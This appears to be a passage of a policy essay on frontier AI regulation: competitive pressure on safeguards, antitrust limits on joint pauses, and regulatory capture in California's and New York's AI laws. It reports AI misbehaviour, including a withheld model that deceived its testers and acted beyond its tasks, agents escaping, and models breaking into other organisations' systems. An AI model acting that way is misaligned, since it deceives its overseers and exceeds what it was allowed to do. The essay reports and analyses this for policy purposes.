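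Meta's thresholds depend on rivals in a less obvious way. According to METR's quotation of the policy, they turn on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a competitor sells a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's later release doesn't affect the measurement.

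The case for these exceptions is strongest for deliberate misuse. If someone who wants to make a weapon can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the request may cost a developer money without preventing any harm. That reasoning fails for accidents, because an escaped agent can do harm even if a rival's agent has also escaped. If each company's carelessness creates an independent 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, two careless companies together create a chance of almost 4%.

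An invented example shows how a conditional promise can both protect and weaken a norm. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard. The table gives their monthly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A drops it | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

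A earns more that month by dropping the safeguard, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs' position after the Hugging Face attack.

Now suppose B has promised to keep the safeguard only as long as A does. If A drops it and B finds out after one month, A earns 14 in the first month and 8 in each of the next eleven, for a total of 102. A would earn 120 by keeping the safeguard all year, so B's threat to drop it too gives A a reason to keep it. But if B takes nine months to notice, A earns 150 by cheating. With these figures, A gains from cheating if B takes more than four months to notice, so a conditional promise works only when rivals can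 check each other's safeguards quickly.

Many safeguards cannot be seen from outside, so B may also mistakenly believe that A has cut its testing and cut its own in response. A then sees a real cut and follows, and both end up earning 8 with weaker protection, although neither meant to start a race. In the clauses, developers set out when they may relax their safeguards, but they have written much less about when they must restore them.

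When a clause lets developers relax their safeguards if any competitor drops its own, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the whole group. This risk grows with the number of rivals. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year, a developer with one rival has a 5% chance of gaining an excuse to relax. With nine rivals, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

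### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did not use rivals' behaviour as a reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026) summarises Wall Street Journal reporting in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writing that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

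OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes put itself at a disadvantage for safety while its rivals keep selling. If a competitor releases a model that deceives its testers in the same way, journalists and regulators can point to OpenAI's decision and ask why the competitor did not do the same.

But this was an easier case than some that may follow. OpenAI already had a new flagship model on sale, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Businesses also don't want an agent that opens applications without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's interest. California was investigating the company at the time. A model that pleased every customer but could help a stranger make a weapon would be a harder test of the norm.

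### What happened to the largest platforms' risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act is an earlier test of whether risk reports from a small group of companies become similar in form or in substance. Its risk-reporting rules cover about two dozen online platforms and search engines, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each company must assess the risks its service creates, including illegal content, harm to children and interference in elections. It must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish a report.

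Companies published the first large batch of reports in November 2024. Many companies scored a risk as if no safeguards existed, listed the safeguards, and then scored the risk that remained. Auditors and corporate risk managers have long used this method, so its use here is a good example of DiMaggio and Powell's third cause.

The reports shared omissions as well. A March 2025 review by the Center for Democracy & Technology Europe and other civil society groups found that companies concentrated on what users posted and paid too little attention to the design of their services, such as the systems that choose what each person sees next. The reports also gave little data on whether safeguards worked. Two platforms might both call the remaining risk to teenagers "medium" without saying whether that meant one teenager in a hundred or one in ten.

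The European Commission's preliminary findings against Temu, a shopping site, show that a company can produce a risk assessment without closely examining its own risks. In July 2025 the Commission found that Temu's assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials had made test purchases and concluded that shoppers were very likely to encounter illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. In February 2026 the Commission also provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from addictive features such as endless scrolling, the kind of design risk the civil society groups had said companies neglected.

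A shop, an encyclopedia and a video service have good reasons to write about different dangers, yet these platforms' reports became similar in their methods and omissions. AI developers differ less from one another, so their frameworks will probably converge too, especially since SB 53 prescribes the topics. A regulator that oversees only a few companies can check their reports itself, as officials did in the Temu case when they bought products and compared them with the company's report. California and New York cannot yet check a model against its developer's report in this way.

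### When every developer overlooks the same danger

The leading developers' frameworks of December 2025 had a gap on misalignment and loss of control. All five developers treated cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as main categories of risk, but only Google DeepMind and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control as one, according to METR's summary. The other three, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

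Five companies are too few to prove that the missing category mattered. Google and xAI may have had similar incidents that they did not notice or disclose. OpenAI also studied related dangers without making them a main category. Still, a regulator that had treated the most common list of risks as best practice would have approved the omission.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that a gap in every framework may reveal a problem nobody yet knows how to solve, in which case more research is needed. But companies may also leave something out because they copied a policy that lacked it. The state can ask whether anyone outside the industry has a workable method. If someone does, the developers have less excuse for the gap.

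Relying on the same evaluators could give developers another shared weakness. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. An evaluator with access to several companies can spot what one of them is missing. But if its method has a flaw, that flaw may affect all of the companies and the officials checking them.

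Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Evaluators should learn far more from this access than from a published framework. The arrangement would protect better against shared mistakes if the companies used different evaluators, or if evaluators switched companies every year or two.

### Agreeing on safety without restraining competition

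A few rival developers can easily meet and agree on a common safety standard, but American competition law limits what they may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification.

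A joint pause in AI development looks much like a limit on output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer would stop work on a model that failed a danger test, and rivals would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the problem.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to a pause. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little to challenge. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court might find it illegal without considering safety. Felstead thinks an intermediate version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, would be easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. For companies to keep to a pause, it also needs clear commitments, checks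 and penalties, which are evidence of an agreement.

A safety argument might not protect the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI more leniently, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not the companies' customers. But a company could face years of litigation and triple damages before finding out.

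*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September 2026 calling for developers to pace their work, and that by evening Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with its direction. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

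Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argued that the executives had agreed to slow progress below the pace competition would produce, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers did not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

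Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behaviour, and none of the four executives had announced a date, a limit or a penalty. The plaintiffs could look for stronger evidence in the companies' private contacts. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Working together on tests is very different from agreeing to release fewer models, but a court may have to decide which the companies did.

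The Trump administration reacted coldly to AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a later request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

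Competition lawyers disagree about how much legal protection companies need to cooperate on safety. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop legal uncertainty from deterring legitimate cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. For example, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue.

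One contributor warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Makers of steel electrical conduit did something like this in 1980, when a fire-safety association was about to approve a cheaper plastic rival. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic conduit, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. AI developers could similarly agree on a safety test that they can afford but a start-up can't.

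Antitrust guidance would help with ordinary cooperation, such as sharing jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum or writing a common test. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue even if the companies had a letter from the Justice Department. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a stated danger level, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. California's proposed "speed limits" on self-improving AI would work this way.

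Companies can still slow down separately without such a law. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reports, and Fortune reported a second pause in September after another escape. On the night of the executives' statements, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sixteen days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without needing a waiver or a rival's consent.

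## Whether a small industry captures its regulator more easily

A few large companies can organise against a rule more easily than thousands of plant owners can. Industry lobbying preceded deep cuts to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although the public record does not prove capture in the strict sense. Past cases suggest that the number of firms matters less than how much a regulator depends on any one of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw roughly 800 American savings institutions, yet one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's budget.

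### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that commentators blame capture for almost any regulatory failure. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, a critic must show:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the critic wrong;
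- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry meant to cause this move, and that its efforts plausibly explain an appreciable part of it.

An industry's motive to capture its regulator is not enough to show that it did so. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. He expected the commission to come round to the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

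Suppose a state office requires sixty days of tests before a developer releases a model, then cuts the requirement to ten. If the developer's experiments showed that every known danger appeared within ten days, and the office's staff repeated them with the same result, the office changed the rule because of good evidence. If the developer only bought advertisements and asked for meetings, it was lobbying, which doesn't by itself explain why the office changed the rule. It would be capture if the developer knew that some dangers took a month to appear, got the testing period cut by threatening to fund the governor's opponent, and kept doing the same with other rules.

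Firms can capture a regulator to make rules stricter or weaker. Early scholars worried mostly about companies that used regulation to keep out competitors. In recent decades the concern has more often been that firms will get a rule or its enforcement weakened, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They also call capture weak if it reduces a law's benefits but leaves the public better off than with no law, and strong if it would be better to repeal the law or replace it completely.

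*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, gives a reason for their caution: lazy, short-sighted or incompetent officials can also produce policies that favour an industry.

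### Organising ten companies and organising thousands of plants

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily because each member keeps a larger share of what the group wins. Suppose repealing a rule would save an industry $100 million a year, and a campaign for repeal would cost $5 million. If ten companies share the saving equally, each gains $10 million, so any one could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. If 11,740 plants share it, each gains about $8,500. No plant would pay for the campaign alone, and every manager would prefer to let the others contribute.

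If repeal cost California's 39 million residents $100 million a year, each would lose about $2.50, too little to make most people write to a legislator. George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971 and concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His examples included occupational licences, which limit competition from newcomers.

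Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gains from it. Carpenter and Moss reject this method, citing the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others. Anyone who looks for winners will therefore find them, whether or not they influenced the law.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. On this view, officials must seek advice from companies that have a stake in the rules. The argument is stronger if officials also hope to work for those companies or rely on their fees.

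But a large industry can solve Olson's problem by forming a trade association. As Olson recognised, an association can attract members with members-only benefits, such as training or technical advice, and spend part of the dues on lobbying. The American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute represent the owners of many plants covered by the federal Risk Management Program. In 2017 they and other trade groups asked the EPA to reconsider stricter accident-prevention rules it had issued in the last days of the Obama administration.

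The EPA withdrew most of those additions in 2019, during President Trump's first term. In 2024, under President Biden, it restored and extended them, for example by requiring some plants to study safer technologies. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* recounts that industry groups sued over the 2024 rule and petitioned the agency to reconsider it. The EPA refused in December 2024, then announced a reconsideration in March 2025, after Trump returned to office.

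EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) sets out the agency's new plan. A note from the law firm Holland & Knight, *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, calls the plan a "near-complete reversal". The plan covers 14 issues and was still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

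The EPA justifies the proposal partly by citing a fall in accidents between 2014 and 2023. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, replies in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that those years came before the main parts of the 2024 rule took effect. The group also counts 335 accidents in that period that affected people or property outside a plant.

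This history shows that thousands of plants can lobby as persistently as ten companies, but it does not establish that they captured the EPA. Although the proposal would give the industry much of what it wanted, an agency the industry controlled would hardly have written the rules of 2017 and 2024. The EPA also changed direction each time the presidency changed party, so elections explain the reversals at least as well as lobbying does.

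### How lawmakers narrowed SB 53

Olson's argument works best when all the firms want the same thing, but AI developers often disagree. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI originally opposed it. Anthropic argued in a letter to legislators that without the bill, developers under competitive pressure might cut back their safety work and disclosures, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill before endorsing it, according to San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organisation.

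The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold, lowered the fines, narrowed the definition of an incident, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also barred local governments from regulating frontier models.

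The committee does not say which group asked for each change. The industry did not get everything it wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said in a joint letter that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They asked for at least sixty days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and called the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks unnecessary. The final act gives companies no such grace period and keeps the summaries.

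The three groups also objected to the revenue threshold, although it exempts many companies from the heavier duties. They argued that a small developer could build a dangerous model, and cited DeepSeek to show how influential such a company can be. Raising the threshold may therefore have answered some opponents, but these groups had not asked for it.

San Francisco Public Press asked for correspondence about the bill between its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and industry representatives. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials withheld the records under an exemption in California law. Without them, outsiders cannot tell who proposed the narrower definition of an incident.

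### How New York adopted California's text

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing it with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments". The governor signs the original bill, and in return legislators introduce a second bill with the changes she wants. The table compares the bill the legislature first passed with the amended law.

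| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Theft of model weights | Developer had to report it in every case | Developer must report it if death or injury results |
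| Smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs | A specific clause covered them | No specific clause |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Companies and investors campaigned hard against the original bill. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, a group supported by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. The group sent residents text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

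Both sides also raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reports that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other sponsor, helped host one that brought in about $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions.

One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources believed a political committee opposed to the bill had "scared" the governor. But Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. If so, the governor was not simply adopting the local industry's requests.

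City & State (2025) reports that legislative leaders recovered some of what they had lost before the signing. The final act goes beyond SB 53 by letting DIGIT write rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the core transparency duties largely intact in its analysis, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It adds that matching laws may make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, which is a legitimate reason for some of the changes.

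The narrowing of the two bills is the strongest evidence of capture in AI regulation so far. The public would benefit from an early report of stolen model weights, and California's definition of an incident later excluded OpenAI's escaped agents. Policy also moved towards the industry's position twice within a few months. The cause is harder to prove, because Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, which gave California legislators a reason to write one he would sign, and nobody has published a company's request for the narrower definition.

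Even if documents prove that companies knowingly weakened the reporting rules, the result would be weak capture, because both states still have published frameworks, penalties and incident reports that they would lack without the acts. The acts also do not closely fit Stigler's account of firms that use regulation to keep out competitors. The revenue threshold spares most start-ups, so most of the burden falls on established companies.

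### Public attention and several governments

A small group of famous companies attracts more attention than thousands of obscure plants. Someone who would never read a rule about ammonia tanks may have an opinion about ChatGPT. That attention should weaken Stigler's argument, because voters who care about an issue are harder to ignore. In polls, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators backed it, according to San Francisco Public Press. That support did not stop the governor from having the bill rewritten.

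Capture is also harder when several states regulate, because a company that wins over one regulator must still persuade the others. This protection weakens when states copy one another's laws. After the industry obtained a narrower incident definition in California, New York copied it along with the rest of the text. But a later state can also undo an earlier state's concessions. Illinois followed much of the same model but added the kind of independent audit that California had removed.

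A single federal regulator would remove this protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could capture such an agency, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and teaching, could also bend it to their interests. Carpenter and Moss accept that groups other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator. A law that kept lawyers from losing work to AI but did nothing for their clients might be an example of such capture.

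### Election spending in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

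*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The most expensive contest was Bores's Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat an author of the RAISE Act without gaining an obvious ally.

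The networks did little better in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

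Money can influence officials even when the candidates it supports lose. Carpenter and Moss describe models in which an official wants to serve the public but gives way because a company threatens political retaliation. A governor who saw millions spent against Bores might give way to avoid becoming the next target. Such a decision is hard to detect, since the official has no reason to admit it.

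The strict definition of capture requires more than this possibility. The spending shows that donors tried to affect policy, but researchers have not traced a rule change to it. Threats have not silenced the industry's critics either. Gounardes introduced a tougher RAISE Act in October, and California legislators proposed limits on self-improving AI in December. Because the two networks backed different policies, their combined spending is a poor measure of pressure for weaker regulation.

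### When regulators rely on the companies' knowledge

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of Boeing shows the danger of a regulator relying on one company's knowledge. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, a long-standing practice that meant the agency didn't need to hire specialists in every part of an aircraft.

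Boeing made the system more powerful during development, but some of the officials responsible for pilot training did not know. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it. The deception is evidence of misconduct, but it does not by itself show that the FAA had taken Boeing's side.

Delegating safety work to manufacturers is closer to capture, because aircraft makers had lobbied for more of it for years. Congress expanded delegation in October 2018, shortly before the first crash. But the FAA had already certified the 737 MAX in 2017, so the law did not cause its approval. Delegation also had a legitimate purpose, since it reduced the number of specialists the FAA needed. The case is stronger evidence of a dangerous dependence on Boeing than of capture. Regulators who relied less on Boeing provided a check after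 the second crash, when China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

State AI offices have few technical staff and could become just as dependent on developers. Early research on this risk collected opinions more than measurements. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting by the industry, thirteen advocacy, and ten its influence on academic research. The interviews show which kinds of influence experts worried about, but not how often companies changed a rule.

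*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example of academic influence, an article that called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. Five of its seventeen signatories, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. A legislator who knew this might reasonably have read the article differently. The omission does not show that the advice was wrong or that anyone changed a law because of it.

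A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found less industry dominance than one might expect in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

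Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. If companies were doing so, businesses should have cited more sources than other groups. However, citation counts do not measure persuasion, and a company can make its best case in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work in which well-funded businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The study therefore makes capture through technical comments look less likely, but it does not rule out other routes.

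### Officials and experts who know the companies well

Regulators can also grow too close to a firm by working beside its staff. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to prevent the financial crisis. Employees told him that colleagues deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their findings to reach agreement. One said he saw capture set in within weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

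Carpenter and Moss use the term "cultural capture" for officials who adopt an industry's way of thinking, perhaps without noticing. They hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture, so a critic must show that the industry, here the banks, deliberately encouraged this thinking for its own benefit. Beim's interviews do not meet that standard, because they describe deference to the banks but attribute much of it to the Federal Reserve's own management.

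Examiners inside the banks also gave regulators the knowledge to reject five banks' living wills in 2016. An AI regulator that placed staff at developers would face the same trade-off between knowledge and the risk of capture. It could move examiners to a different company every two or three years, although each would need time to learn the new developer's systems. With only ten developers, an examiner might work at several during a career, which would help them compare developers but also build friendships across the industry.

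AI policy experts often change employers. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, names 18 writers and advisers and notes that six have new employers. Three now work at California's Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, two at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

Before joining Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. More than a decade earlier, he contributed a chapter to the part of Carpenter and Moss's book about how agencies limit industry influence. His career illustrates how few people have the experience that governments, research institutes and companies all want.

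None of these moves is evidence of capture. The Carnegie report discloses them and where each person did the work, and hiring a former official may lead a company to take regulators more seriously. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer might avoid offending it. New York generally bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years. A longer or wider ban would reduce the temptation, but it could also deter the few qualified people from joining the state.

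### Who pays for the regulator

Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, told a Senate hearing that the bank's fees covered 12–15% of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. In 2007 the agency's director, John Reich, wrote to his staff that the bank's chief executive, whom he called "my largest constituent", wanted to have lunch with him.

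The agency's examiners had found poor lending practices at the bank for five years in a row. They repeatedly told managers to fix them, but the agency took no formal enforcement action until 2008. Meanwhile, it kept out the FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits. It denied the FDIC's examiner access to data, refused for months to give him a desk at the bank and rejected his requests to review loan files.

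The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the agency's behaviour as capture. The evidence is stronger than in the New York Fed case. The agency failed to enforce its own findings, which plainly harmed the public. It also used the bank's figures to argue against stricter lending guidance that would have cut the bank's loan volume by a third. But Levin's statement contains more evidence of what officials did than of how the bank influenced them.

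Officials could also have made the same mistakes without any pressure if they sincerely believed that a profitable bank was a safe one. An examiner wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank, because it had not suffered serious losses.

The Office of Thrift Supervision was vulnerable to capture because it was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and banks had some choice of regulator. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee's report, explains that each institution's fee depended on its size, condition and complexity. A large bank could change its legal form and take its fees to another agency. An agency that competes for these fees has a financial reason to be lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the crisis.

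New York's Department of Financial Services will also charge large frontier developers the full cost of administering the act, divided into "pro rata shares", according to the New York State Senate's text. The text does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If eight developers paid equally, each would cover 12.5% of the cost, about the same share as Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's budget.

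A frontier AI developer in New York has much less power to threaten its regulator's budget by leaving than a large bank had over the Office of Thrift Supervision. When a large bank left, that agency lost the bank's fees unless it raised everyone else's. Suppose New York's office costs $8 million a year and eight developers pay $1 million each. If one stops operating in the state, the other seven pay about $1.14 million each and the office still has $8 million.

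A developer cannot choose a more lenient regulator and keep serving New York, because payment is a condition of operating there. The office can impose a penalty equal to any unpaid amount. Its main financial weakness is that state lawmakers approve the department's budget. A developer that wanted a weaker regulator would have more to gain from lobbying lawmakers to cut the office's staff than from threatening to leave.
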